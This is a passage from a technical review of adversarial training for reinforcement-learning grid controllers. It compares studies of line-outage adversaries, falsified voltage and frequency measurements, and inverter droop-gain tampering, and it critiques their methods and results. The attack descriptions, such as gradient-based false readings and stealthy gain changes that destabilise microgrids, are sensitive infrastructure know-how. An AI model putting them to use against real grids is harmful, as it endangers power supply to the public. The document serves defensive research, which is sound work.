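The agent from the competition without an opponent lost the most, as one would expect if practice against outages helps. But the agents came from different teams, so they may also have differed in learning algorithm, allowed actions and amount of training. The three NeurIPS agents were also stronger than zenghsh3 without attacks. The falls among those three range from 10 to 29 points, a wider spread than the gap between lujixiang and zenghsh3, so something other than exposure to the opponent must matter a good deal. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw a firm conclusion with only one strong agent from the WCCI competition. To isolate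 the effect of training against an opponent, one would have to train the same agent twice, with and without the opponent.

They also measured prevention separately. At each step, they simulated the loss of each attackable line and gave that outage a score $S$ of 1 if no line became overloaded and 0 otherwise. The N-1 reward is a weighted sum of these scores, ordered from worst to best:

$$R_t=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,S_{(j),t},\qquad w_j=\exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right)$$

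Here $n$ is the number of attackable lines. Omnes and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the worst 20% of outages carry 95% of the weight. With ten lines, the worst outage carries about 78% of the weight and the next 17%. One dangerous line therefore cuts the reward to 22% of its maximum, whereas a plain average would fall only to 90%.

They computed this reward over 24 simulated weeks without an opponent. The agent rl_agnet had the highest reward in almost every week, and an outage on any of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under reco_powerline. But binbinchen and lujixiang did about as well as reco_powerline, even though they had scored four to five times as much in the competition with the opponent. Omnes and colleagues think these two rely on correcting problems after an outage, which the N-1 reward doesn't measure because it is based on overloads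 before the controller can respond. A low N-1 reward is therefore not a failure in itself, but it does suggest that facing random outages is not enough to teach a controller to prepare for them. In some heavily loaded weeks, no agent stayed prepared for long.

### A learned adversary

Pan and colleagues came much closer to making the missing comparison. They used the KAIST agent, which won the WCCI competition, on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, again part of the IEEE 118-bus network. An episode lasted up to 864 steps, or three days. The adversary could trip one of about a sixth of the lines every 50 steps, or about every four hours, nearly six times as often as in the competition. Pan and colleagues had excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, so the test covers only outages that a good controller had some chance of surviving.

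They first measured the damage to undefended agents. Without attacks, the KAIST agent survived 738 steps on average over ten scenarios. Tripping lines uniformly at random reduced this to 55 steps, choosing them in proportion to their power flow to 44, and the learned adversary to 35. The PARL agent, which had already done well against an opponent when it won the NeurIPS competition, survived all 864 steps without attacks, 104 under random outages and 7 under the learned adversary. In most runs the learned adversary needed only one outage to cause a blackout. On a smaller 14-bus grid, for instance, it tripped the line between buses 2 and 3 and overloaded three others, while a random outage typically overloaded none.

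An adversary trained against one agent often worked on others. The one trained against the KAIST agent stopped the NANYANG agent, third in the WCCI competition, after 98 steps. An adversary trained against the NANYANG agent took 186 steps, so it had clearly not found the worst case. The minimum in the max-min objective is hard to reach even when the controller is fixed. Results also depended on which agent the adversary trained against, and the KAIST agent kept running for 444 steps against an adversary trained on a much weaker agent.

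To defend the KAIST agent, Pan and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs (rounds of training) without an adversary and then for another 100 with one. They repeated this with each of the three adversaries. The table below gives the score, again on a scale from −100 to 100, followed by the number of steps survived.

| Trained against | No attack | Random outages | Weighted random outages | Learned adversary |
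|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.2 ± 3.4; 738 ± 26 | −72.1 ± 1.2; 65 ± 13 | −72.9 ± 5.1; 44 ± 4 | −76.5 ± 2.6; 46 ± 10 |
| Random outages | 42.2 ± 6.9; 746 ± 59 | −60.2 ± 7.8; 102 ± 32 | −51.4 ± 0.3; 141 ± 7 | −85.7 ± 0.8; 24 ± 8 |
| Weighted random outages | 44.9 ± 1.1; 776 ± 9 | −69.3 ± 7.6; 91 ± 40 | −54.9 ± 5.3; 108 ± 22 | −82.8 ± 4.5; 39 ± 16 |
| Learned adversary | 56.3 ± 0.1; 864 ± 0 | −24.1 ± 3.6; 308 ± 32 | −16.3 ± 1.7; 419 ± 6.7 | −39.0 ± 4.9; 333 ± 16 |

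Pan and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times and kept its lowest score. Each entry is the average of these scores over three models, with the standard error after the ± sign.

Under the learned adversary, the defended agent survived 333 steps instead of 46, or about 28 hours instead of less than four. At one attack every 50 steps, that is roughly six outages instead of one. On average, the agent still blacked out on the second day of three. Its score under attack rose from −76.5 to −39.0, which is still well below the score for doing nothing on an unattacked grid. Its score without attacks also rose, from 41.2 to 56.3, perhaps because the ordinary scenarios already include maintenance and other outages.

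Agents trained against random outages did no better under the learned adversary than the undefended agent, with 24 and 39 steps compared with its 46. They went through the same adversarial phase, so extra training alone doesn't explain why the agent in the last row did so much better. Surprisingly, training against the learned adversary was also the best preparation for random outages (308 steps, compared with 102 for the agent trained on them).

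Pan and colleagues attribute this to the more difficult training situations that a stronger adversary creates. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because random outages blacked out the undefended agent almost as quickly as the learned adversary did. Perhaps a learned adversary repeatedly attacks the same few critical lines, and a controller learns more easily from a consistent opponent. If so, some of the gain would disappear against an attacker who chose other lines. The learned adversary was trained against the undefended KAIST agent, and Pan and colleagues left further rounds of training to future work. The 333 steps therefore don't measure how long the defended agent would survive against the worst adversary for it.

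One of their examples shows how a single outage turns into a blackout. At step 0, the adversary trips the line between substations 9 and 10, once with the undefended agent in control and once with the defended one. A step later, the line between 4 and 5 is overloaded under the undefended agent, while the defended agent has spread the flow to keep that line within its limit. By step 6, half an hour after the outage, the trouble under the undefended agent has spread to several lines, and a blackout soon follows. The defended agent keeps the grid running. Under Grid2Op's default rule, the line between 4 and 5 would disconnect after two overloaded steps and its power would shift to neighbouring lines, which fits this sequence. The example doesn't show whether the defended agent responded better to the outage or had already arranged the grid more favourably.

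### Outage tests and defences since 2025

Both studies are early, and both rely on agents from the 2020 competitions. In *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience*, Bensalah and colleagues (2025) used the 36-substation grid again, with an opponent much like the one in the NeurIPS competition. They trained their controller with three standard algorithms in succession (PPO, trust region policy optimisation and advantage actor-critic), starting each from the network the previous one had produced. The controller survived at least 24 hours in 84 of 100 test scenarios and lasted an average of 861 steps (about three days) out of a possible 2,000.

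The 84% is weak evidence for adversarial training, because Bensalah and colleagues didn't train a version without attacks for comparison or report a score on an unattacked grid. They also rewarded the controller during training for states that would survive the loss of a line, so the benefit could come from the reward rather than the opponent. With one attack a day, surviving 24 hours means surviving about one outage.

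Their comparison of algorithms also has problems. The success rate varied from 39% to 84% with the order of the three algorithms, but they trained each order only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. PPO alone survived 0 steps on average after 16,000 iterations, although PPO as the first stage of the successful sequence reached about 108 after 11,200. Two orders have identical results on every measure, and the text gives different numbers for one of them.

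Results also depend heavily on how the test is set up. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports twelve variants of a PPO agent on a 14-bus grid with an opponent. None completed an episode, and all survived less than 5% of the steps. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) rewarded agents for low line loading, less frequent switching and staying close to the original topology. These agents survived 90.33% of the steps with up to four random line outages a day, compared with 97.68% with up to two and 94.83% with none. Outages are unlikely to have improved survival, so differences of three points in this test are probably noise.

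Other researchers build protection against outages into the controller instead of relying on training. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) removes every substation arrangement that would leave a load or generator connected to the grid through a single line. Losing one line then can't directly disconnect a load or generator, whatever the policy has learned, but it can still overload other lines.

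*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* describes an agent that simulates possible line outages before choosing each action. It takes the ten actions its network ranks highest, simulates each with all lines intact and with each line removed in turn, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every candidate leads to an overload after some outage, it picks the action that works best with all lines in service. The check leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascade within three steps. Omnes and colleagues hoped to avoid this kind of online simulation, although limiting it to ten actions reduces the number of simulations needed.

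In a 2026 competition, the AI4RealNet challenge, a controller based mainly on optimisation and short simulations completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) reports that its learned components gave no statistically detectable benefit. The controller is therefore a strong baseline for controllers trained with one adversary, and it needs little or no learning. It plans for scheduled outages but leaves attacks out of its simulations. It also deliberately opens certain lines and keeps them out of service, which helped in the competition but reduces redundancy, and an attacker able to target another line could exploit this. The paper suggests training against several adversaries as a next step.

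### Several outages at once

The N-1 criterion covers the loss of one element, but an attacker may remove several. A grid with 59 lines can lose two lines in 1,711 ways and three in 32,509. Simulating every combination at every step soon becomes impractical, which strengthens the case for an adversary that learns which combinations to try.

The failures of Bensalah and colleagues' controller also involved multiple outages. In 10 of the 16 failures, an attack on an important line came just before scheduled maintenance on a nearby parallel line. Bensalah and colleagues attribute the other six to coordinated attacks on several lines at one substation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which lists attacks on several lines in the same step as future work. Such attacks are routine in a newer Grid2Op environment. In the 118-bus test used by *Physics Informed Reinforcement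 Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can disconnect up to three lines in one step, one in each of three areas, and the controller may act on at most one line and one substation per area.

Wei (2025), in *Resilient Power System Operation with Reinforcement Learning*, trains a defender and an attacker together for this problem, known as N-k. The task is dispatch: the defender sets the output of power plants and, if necessary, disconnects some customers. It doesn't switch lines. The attacker may remove any lines and generators it likes, up to a total of $k$:

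$$\sum_{\text{lines}} u_i+\sum_{\text{generators}} u_g\le k$$

where $u$ is 1 for an element the attacker removes and 0 for the others. The defender minimises the cost of normal operation plus the cost after the worst such attack. That second cost includes unserved electricity, which customers notice directly, unlike an overloaded line.

This is the full max-min problem, so the two sides can end up circling as they both learn. To counter this, Wei gives them different learning rates, so that the slower learner changes little while the faster one adapts to it. The defender also receives the attacker's Q-values, which are the attacker's estimates of how damaging each outage would be. In the earlier example, the defender could see before the attacker switched that an outage of B was almost as attractive to it as an outage of A. A real attacker would not share its Q-values, but the defender can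 learn from them in simulation, where the same engineer controls both sides. The reward also includes a penalty based on how far the defender violates the grid's limits. Wei reports stable learning on two benchmark grids.

### Attacks on inverter settings

An attacker can also change how equipment behaves while leaving it connected. *Destabilizing attack and robust defense for inverter-based microgrids* (Wang and Pal, 2023) studies this in microgrids, where solar panels and batteries supply power through electronic inverters. Grid operators can adjust the inverters' controllers remotely to obtain regulation services, so an intruder might adjust them too.

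The settings they examined are the gains of droop control, a simple rule by which inverters share a load without communicating. In its common form, each inverter lowers its frequency as it supplies more power:

$$f=f_0-m\,(P-P_0)$$

where $P$ is its power output, $f_0$ and $P_0$ are reference values, and $m$ is the droop gain. Suppose two inverters have gains of 1 and 2 hertz per p.u., and the load rises by 0.3 p.u. Both must settle at the same frequency, so the first supplies an extra 0.2 p.u., the second supplies 0.1, and the frequency falls by 0.2 hertz.

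The rule also creates a feedback loop, since a change in an inverter's frequency alters the power it supplies, which then alters its frequency. With moderate gains, a small disturbance fades. If the gains are too high, the inverters overcorrect for each other's changes and the oscillations grow. Small-signal stability is the ability to return to normal after a small disturbance. It depends on all the gains together, so an attacker might destabilise a microgrid by modestly changing the gains of several inverters, without setting any single gain to an extreme value.

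Wang and Pal modelled the attack as a Markov decision process and trained an attacker to find the least-effort path to instability. They modelled the defence as an adversarial Markov decision process, in which the defender learns a strategy that withstands the attack. They used the twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm (TD3) for both. TD3 handles continuous actions, so it suits droop gains, which can take any value in a range, whereas a line is either in service or not. They tested the method in simulation on a microgrid with 4 inverters and on the IEEE 123-bus system with 10 inverters.

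The equipment under attack runs conventional droop control, and only the attacker and defender are learned. The study is therefore less direct evidence about protecting a learned grid controller than Pan and colleagues' experiments. It extends adversarial training to attacks that are harder to notice than an outage, because each change of gain could pass for a routine adjustment until the microgrid starts to oscillate.

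## Adversarial training against falsified measurements

An adversary that falsifies measurements is easier to train against than one that trips lines. The training program alters only the measurements sent to the controller, so the grid simulation does not need to change. The program also does not need to train a second network, because it can use the gradients of the controller's own network to find harmful false measurements. Chung and Zhang trained a Volt-VAR controller this way, then counted its voltage violations under attack.

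### Chung and Zhang's training loop

Their controller is a double deep Q-network. An ordinary deep Q-network learns by comparing its estimated Q-value for the action it took with a target, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. That target tends to be too high because it uses the maximum of several uncertain estimates. The double version reduces this bias by using the current network to pick the next action and an older copy, called the target network, to estimate its value.

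Chung and Zhang added 20 solar systems to the 123-bus feeder. They took 15 load profiles from PowerGym, used ten for training, two for evaluation and three for testing, and scaled the loads at random to between 80% and 120% of their usual size. They then trained three agents for 9,000 simulated days each: one without attacks, one against FGSM and one against PGD. For the PGD agent, the loop runs as follows:

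1. Draw 512 recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from a memory that holds up to 100,000.
2. From episode 1,000 onwards, with probability 0.5, run 20 steps of PGD on the voltages in the next state $s'$ and call the result $s'_{\text{adv}}$. Otherwise, let $s'_{\text{adv}}=s'$.
3. Choose an action for the current state $s$, usually the one with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one.
4. Store $(s,a,r,s'_{\text{adv}})$ in the memory.
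5. Adjust the network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards a target computed from $s'_{\text{adv}}$.
6. Every 2,000 steps, copy the current network into the target network.

The published listing can't be exactly what they ran, because it would pair the new action from step 3 with an old action's reward. Presumably the agent acts in the simulator first, and the attack alters the resulting state before it is stored in memory. In the listing, the controller chooses its actions from the true state $s$, so the false readings affect training only through the target in step 5.

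The attacks start at episode 1,000 because strong perturbations early in training made learning unstable. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with their line-tripping adversary. Chung and Zhang wanted the agent to have a stable policy before the attacks began, but whether it did depends on how often the probability of a random action shrinks, which they don't specify. That probability starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9995 each time it shrinks. If it shrinks once per episode, the agent was still acting at random 61% of the time when the attacks began. If it shrinks at every hourly step, it had reached its minimum of 1% by about episode 384.

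### Violations under FGSM and PGD

Chung and Zhang tested each agent on 50 simulated days, or 1,200 hourly steps, with the same attack settings as in training.

| Trained against | Tested under | Reward per day | Total violations | Switchings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No attack | −7.11 | 650 | Not reported |
| Nothing | FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 | Not reported |
| Nothing | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 | Not reported |
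| FGSM | No attack | −6.88 | Not reported | Not reported |
| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| PGD | No attack | −6.73 | Not reported | Not reported |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

Under PGD, the undefended agent had between four and five buses out of limits in an average hour, and the PGD-trained agent had none on any of the 50 days. Training against FGSM removed 95% of the violations that PGD caused, which left one bus out of limits about every five hours.

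The FGSM-trained agent probably did worse under PGD because it had practised on a narrower range of false readings. FGSM moved 92.1% of the voltage readings by the full 0.1 p.u., whereas PGD moved only 43.9% of them that far and left the rest somewhere in between. An agent trained against FGSM therefore sees few readings that are off by, say, 0.04 p.u. (The paper treats these percentages as a sign that PGD's perturbations are less than half as large. They are the share of readings at the bound, so they don't give the average size.)

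The attacks still lowered the PGD-trained agent's reward, from −6.73 to −8.49 under PGD. Since no bus left the band, the whole drop of 1.76 must have come from device wear and power losses. If it were all regulator wear, it would correspond to about 58 extra tap steps a day. The agent also made 39% more switchings under FGSM than under PGD, so false readings still influenced its decisions. Without switching figures for the undefended agent, or for any agent without an attack, it isn't possible to tell how much of the protection came from extra switching.

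These results come from one trained agent of each kind, with no measure of how much they would vary if the training were repeated. The 50 test days are also variations on three load profiles. The difference between 5,437 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 257 and 0 could be.

### Judging the next step at the false state

What the controller learns from an attack depends on the target in step 5. Let $a^*$ be the action it would pick on seeing the false next state:

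$$a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{adv}},a')$$

Chung and Zhang's target is

$$y_{\text{CZ}}=r+\gamma\,Q(s'_{\text{adv}},a^*)$$

In the SA-MDP the grid continues from its true state, so the corresponding target is

$$y_{\text{SA}}=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)$$

Both targets use the same action, but the first assumes that the false voltages are real. (Their loss function also takes the maximum over the target network's Q-values, as an ordinary deep Q-network does, where the double version would let the current network pick the action. Either way, the next step is valued at the false state.)

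A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the Q-values for one regulator, at a true voltage of either 1.00 or 0.93 p.u., are as follows:

| True voltage | Hold the taps | Raise the taps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 p.u. | −4 | −9 |
| 0.93 p.u. | −12 | −6 |

If the voltage is 1.00 and the attacker reports 0.93, the controller raises the taps. The value of future rewards is then −9, compared with −4 without the attack, so the attack reduces it by 5. But $y_{\text{CZ}}$ uses −6, the value of raising the taps when the voltage really is 0.93, and so includes a reduction of only 2.

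The error is worse in the opposite case, where the true voltage is 0.93 and the attacker reports 1.00. The controller then holds the taps, and the future is worth −12 instead of −6. But $y_{\text{CZ}}$ uses −4, which is higher than −6, so the attack looks like an improvement. This can't happen with $y_{\text{SA}}$, because $Q(s',a^*)$ can't exceed the largest Q-value at the true state $s'$, which the ordinary target uses. The case is plausible, because an adversary that wants the controller to take the worst action at a true voltage of 0.93 would report such a reading.

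The target $y_{\text{CZ}}$ would be correct for an adversary that actually shifts the voltages by up to 0.1 p.u. between steps and lets the controller see the result. That is an attack on the grid, like the line outages in the previous section. Training against it encourages the controller to keep voltages near the middle of the band, where a sudden shift does the least harm. It does not train the controller to allow for false readings, but keeping voltages near the middle still gives some protection against them. A bus at 1.00 p.u. can take eight mistaken upward tap steps without exceeding the limit, while a bus at 1.04 p.u. can take only one.

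Changing the target to $y_{\text{SA}}$ would give a more accurate estimate of the harm attacks do, but it wouldn't be enough to make the controller robust. A controller that takes the action with the highest Q-value for the reported state still assumes the report is correct. A robust controller has to consider every true state that could have produced the reading and choose an action that is acceptable in all of them.

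One possible reason the training worked so well is the size of the perturbations. With $\delta$ as wide as the whole permitted band, the voltages in $s'_{\text{adv}}$ carry little information about the true ones, so the network may learn to base its long-term estimates more on device settings and battery charge, which the attacker can't change. The smoother estimates would then make its decisions less sensitive to voltage readings. Chung and Zhang didn't test this, and switching changed between the two attacks, which shows that the agent still used the readings to some extent.

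### A weak baseline

The undefended agent broke the voltage limits 650 times without being attacked, while the PGD-trained agent never broke them when it was receiving false voltages. A controller could therefore stay within the limits on days like these, but the undefended agent had not learned to. Its 650 violations look even worse because the standard 123-bus feeder is the least prone to violations in PowerGym, although the 20 extra solar systems may have made the feeder harder to control.

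Attacks also look more damaging when the agent is poorly trained. If it already runs many buses close to a limit, a small mistake can push them past it. Some of the 5,437 violations under PGD are probably due to poor training rather than the lack of a defence, but the only way to find out how many is to test a better undefended agent.

Chung and Zhang suggest that adversarial training improves exploration, because the agent trained without attacks learned most slowly and reached the lowest reward. If so, other sources of variety might work as well. Chung and Zhang could have tested this by training a fourth agent with random errors of up to 0.1 p.u. in the same readings. If that agent also had no violations, the gradient-based attacks would have added little. Pan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for line outages, which is the main reason their result is more convincing.

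*Deep RL-based Volt-VAR Control and Attack Resiliency for DER-integrated Distribution Grids* shows the same pattern for falsified commands. Kumar and Ravikumar altered the output of a learned controller on a 13-bus feeder, which raised the number of violations in a day from 11 to 840. When they then clipped every command to a fixed range, there were no violations, fewer than before the attack. They found the range by trial, so it probably kept the devices at settings that suited this feeder, regardless of the controller's output. Clipping also helps only if it happens after the point where the attacker can change the command.

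### Retraining frequency controllers

Load-frequency control divides a large grid into areas, and each area has a controller that corrects its own imbalance. The controller tries to bring the area control error to zero:

$$\text{ACE}_i=\Delta P_{\text{tie},i}+\beta_i\,\Delta f_i$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the frequency deviation in area $i$, and $\Delta P_{\text{tie},i}$ is the deviation in power flow between that area and its neighbours. The constant $\beta_i$ converts frequency into power. An attacker who falsifies either measurement can make the controller order too much or too little generation.

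At the 2026 General Meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, proposed a defence for three learned controllers on the IEEE 39-bus system, one in each area. Each controller has an actor, a network that turns five local quantities into a generation order. During training it also has a critic, a network that sees all three areas and estimates Q-values. Dini and colleagues trained the controllers for 1,000 episodes in the ordinary way and then retrained them for 100 with false observations. For controller $i$ with observation $o_i$, the false part is

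$$\delta_i=-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_{o_i}Q_i(s,a)}{\|\nabla_{o_i}Q_i(s,a)\|}$$

Unlike Chung and Zhang's bound, the radius $\epsilon$ limits the total length of the change across all five inputs, so a large change in one leaves less room to change the others. Dini and colleagues advise choosing $\epsilon$ and the number of retraining episodes so that the controllers still behave much as before when there is no attack. They don't report the $\epsilon$ they used.

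The formula has a possible problem. A false observation can do harm only by changing the action, so the relevant gradient is

$$J_{\mu}(o_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(s,a)$$

where $J_\mu(o_i)$ describes how strongly the actor's output responds to each input. But the critic also takes $o_i$ as part of the state $s$. If one computes $\nabla_{o_i}Q_i$ with the action held fixed, the result shows which real change in frequency or power flow would be worst, and a false report of that change may not be the most misleading one. This is much the same confusion as in Chung and Zhang's target.

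In another respect the method is closer to the SA-MDP. The controllers act on the false observations during retraining, and the simulated grid responds from its true state. Their target, however, is

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q'_i\bigl(s_{t+1},\mu'(o_{t+1})\bigr)$$

where $Q'_i$ and $\mu'$ are target copies of the critic and the actors, and $o_{t+1}$ contains the true next observations. The SA-MDP would use false ones there. The critic therefore values each misled action as if the attack ended immediately afterwards.

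The actors' own updates also use true observations, and nothing in the published algorithm directly penalises an actor for responding badly to a false reading. The controllers can still learn to bring the grid back from the unusual states that arise when false readings mislead them, which is useful but isn't the same as resisting the attack.

The tests don't show which of these the controllers learned, because they use random noise instead of gradient-based attacks. Dini and colleagues first added normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to the frequency and tie-line readings in one area. Control deteriorated badly in that area and also worsened in the other two. The disturbance continued for several seconds after the attack ended, because the controllers take as an input the accumulated area control error, which still contained the false values. After the retraining,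 they added the same noise in all three areas at once and judged the frequency deviations acceptable.

The study shows this only as curves and does not give the largest deviation or the recovery time. Random errors are also a much weaker test than the attack used in retraining. The results therefore suggest that the retrained controllers tolerate noisy data, but they do not show how the controllers would cope with an attacker who chooses the errors.

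### Learned and conventional controllers under the same attack

At least one study suggests that learned controllers are not unusually easy to attack, which would make adversarial training less valuable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán simulated a four-generator microgrid disconnected from the main grid. They compared two learned voltage controllers, neither adversarially trained, with two versions of a conventional distributed controller. Frequency control was conventional in every case.

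Shereen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one attacker against each controller to make the true voltages as bad as possible. Each attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u. and each frequency reading by up to 0.6 hertz. They tested every attacker on every controller. The table gives the largest voltage deviation, averaged over the generators and over 50 episodes.

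| Controller | Attacker trained on this controller | Worst of the four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.166 p.u. | 0.169 p.u. |
| Conventional, own readings only | 0.133 p.u. | 0.133 p.u. |
| Learned with PPO | 0.048 p.u. | 0.066 p.u. |
| Learned with advantage actor-critic | 0.068 p.u. | 0.089 p.u. |

The learned controllers did better against every attacker. Shereen and colleagues attribute this partly to the randomness in their actions, which makes it harder to learn an effective attack. If so, a more persistent attacker could remove some of their advantage. The second column supports this concern, because the most harmful attack on each learned controller came from an attacker trained on a conventional one. The PPO controller seems to stay just inside a 5% limit against the attacker trained on it, but not against the most harmful of the four.

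The difference may have a simpler cause. The conventional controller keeps adjusting its voltage setting until the reported voltage reaches the desired value. If the reported voltage is always 0.1 p.u. too low, the true voltage ends up about 0.1 p.u. too high. The learned controllers choose a setting directly from the latest two readings, so an error in those readings need not shift the true voltage by the same amount. In the simulations, raising the permitted error in the readings increased the conventional controllers' voltage deviation by more than the added error, and the learned controllers' by less. However, a controller that responds weakly to false readings can also respond weakly to real voltage problems.

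*DRL2FC* (2024) reports a similar advantage in frequency control. When a frequency reading on a two-area grid was falsified by a constant 0.01 p.u. after an increase in load, the learned controller returned the frequency to normal, while three conventional controllers failed to. The paper also tests false tie-line readings and a tampered control signal. It compares the learned controller only with conventional ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any training against attacks. That would require a comparison with the same learned controller trained without attacks.

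### Emergency load shedding

When voltages stay low after a fault, disconnecting some customers can prevent a wider collapse, but there is little time to check whether a measurement is correct. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) studies a controller that decides how much load to disconnect at three buses of the IEEE 39-bus system. Voltages must return to 0.95 p.u. within four seconds. The attacker tries to stop the controller from disconnecting any load.

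Without an attack, the voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. An iterated version of FGSM that pushed the controller towards the action "disconnect nothing" raised this to 39.4%. The untargeted version raised it to only 0.9%, although it more than doubled the penalty in the reward. An attack that makes the controller's actions worse can therefore have little effect on voltage recovery, the outcome that matters most to an operator.

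The defence corrects the controller's input and involves no adversarial training. The controller receives a short series of recent observations, and Wan and colleagues expect an attacker to change mainly the latest one. They assume that the past observation that differs most from the latest one is closest to the truth, and either copy it over the latest one or swap the two. They apply the correction at only some steps, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict.

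| Attack | Below the recovery curve, undefended | With copying | With swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| One-step FGSM, targeted | 26.9% | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 39.4% | 15.9% | 3.2% |
| Attack on a few inputs, targeted | 36.2% | 8.2% | 17.6% |

Neither version is better against every attack. Wan and colleagues brought the figure below 5% by applying copying at every step. The defence made the unattacked reward about 5% worse but did not increase the time spent below the recovery curve.

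The defence relies on past observations being correct and recent enough to be useful. An attacker who had been changing readings for some time would break the first assumption. The second is weakest just after a fault, when voltages change fastest. The paper argues that an attacker aware of the defence would have to spread its changes more evenly and would do less damage, but it doesn't test that attack.

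### Scheduling electricity, gas and heat

False data can also cause financial losses while the grid stays within its physical limits. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response*, trained a controller that sets prices and operates equipment for a combined supplier of electricity, gas and heat. Their attacker reports a false indoor temperature:

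$$\tilde\tau_t=\bigl(1+\lambda(1-e^{-a(t-t_0)})\bigr)\,\tau_t$$

where $\tau_t$ is the true temperature and $t_0$ is the start of the attack. The error begins at zero and grows gradually towards a fraction $\lambda$ of the true value, so there is no sudden jump to give it away. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$ per hour, for instance, a room at 21°C would appear to be at 21.8°C after one hour and eventually at 23.1°C. The controller then works with a false estimate of how much heat the building needs.

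Li, Ma and colleagues call their defence adversarial training, but it works through a policy regulariser, which penalises the controller when a permitted change in its observation could greatly alter its action. They trained without the penalty for 500 episodes, increased the permitted change over the next 300 and kept it at full size for the last 200. Under attack, the defended controller's economic performance was 10% better than that of a controller trained with the same algorithm but without the defence.

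This gain is measured in money, so it can't be compared with a fall in voltage violations. The attack is also milder than PGD in that its formula doesn't depend on the controller, so it isn't aimed at the readings to which this network is most sensitive.

### Building batteries and a learned adversary

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested adversarial training against a wider range of attacks and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their controller charges and discharges a battery in one house to reduce the electricity it draws from the grid. A single house hardly affects the grid, but an attacker who controlled many houses, or a large industrial site, could create a dangerous surge in demand. Without an attack, the house used 12% less electricity than it would have with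 no controller.

Two standard attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions but raised consumption only to 91% and 93%, because the false readings usually made it charge or discharge slightly more or less than it should. A stronger attack makes the controller charge when it would otherwise discharge, or the reverse. Broda-Milian and colleagues built this attack by grouping the actions into "charge" and "discharge" and computing the perturbation that would move the decision from one group to the other. With the same perturbation bound for both versions of PGD, grouping the actions raised consumption from 89% to 96%.

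As a defence, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained the controller and a learned adversary in alternation. The resulting controller was almost immune to that kind of adversary, and it lost less performance than the ordinary controller under each of the gradient-based attacks they tried. However, it used more electricity than the ordinary controller without an attack, and its total consumption was still higher under some attacks. The defence did reduce demand peaks and sudden changes in demand under attack. They don't recommend the defence in general against white-box attacks in this setting, although they think it could make sense for a large storage plant whose failure would affect the whole grid.

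The size of the perturbations used in training may explain the poor performance without attacks. The adversary in training could change the electricity price by 52% of its range and direct sunlight by 45%, whereas the hardest attack to detect changed most readings by at most 3%. A controller trained on such large errors may learn to give little weight to its readings, even when they are correct.

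The defence was more useful against an attacker without access to the network. This attacker records what the controller sees and does, trains a copy from the recordings and computes false readings for the copy. Grouping the actions made this attack considerably more harmful to the ordinary controller, but added less than half as much harm to the adversarially trained one. Utilities are more likely to face such an attacker because it needs only the controller's inputs and outputs.

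Broda-Milian and colleagues found that limiting a controller to fixed actions can make it more robust with almost no loss of performance in normal operation. Under the attack that was hardest to detect, a controller limited to 20 fixed charging levels increased its consumption by 2.5 percentage points. Two controllers that could choose any level increased theirs by 8.5 and 10.4 points. One of these two used the same learning algorithm as the fixed-level controller, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference. Chung and Zhang's voltage controller also chooses from fixed settings, while Dini and colleagues' frequency controllers produce a continuous output, so their robustness may have differed before any adversarial training began.

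## Training against forecast and model errors

Grid controllers also receive wrong information when nobody is attacking them. A solar forecast misses a passing cloud, a meter fails, or the utility's network model contains the wrong impedance for a line. Several studies train controllers to cope with such errors and call the resulting controllers robust, and some describe the errors as an adversary. This wording can make the results look like evidence of how the controllers would handle attacks.

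The shared vocabulary makes sense because the SA-MDP has the same form as robust optimisation, which power engineers have long used. Robust optimisation lists the possible values of an uncertain quantity and plans for the worst of them. The SA-MDP defines a set of permitted false states and takes the minimum over that set. A controller that does well in this worst case does at least as well for any other error in the set, whatever caused it. If training does not search for the worst case, the controller learns to handle errors typical of its training data, and calling those errors an adversary does not provide that protection.

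### Prediction intervals for solar output and load

Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System*, describe uncertain loads and solar output with conformal prediction, a way of putting an interval around a forecast by looking at how wrong earlier forecasts were. In the simplest version, the interval around a forecast $\hat y_t$ is

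$$[\,\hat y_t-q,\ \hat y_t+q\,]$$

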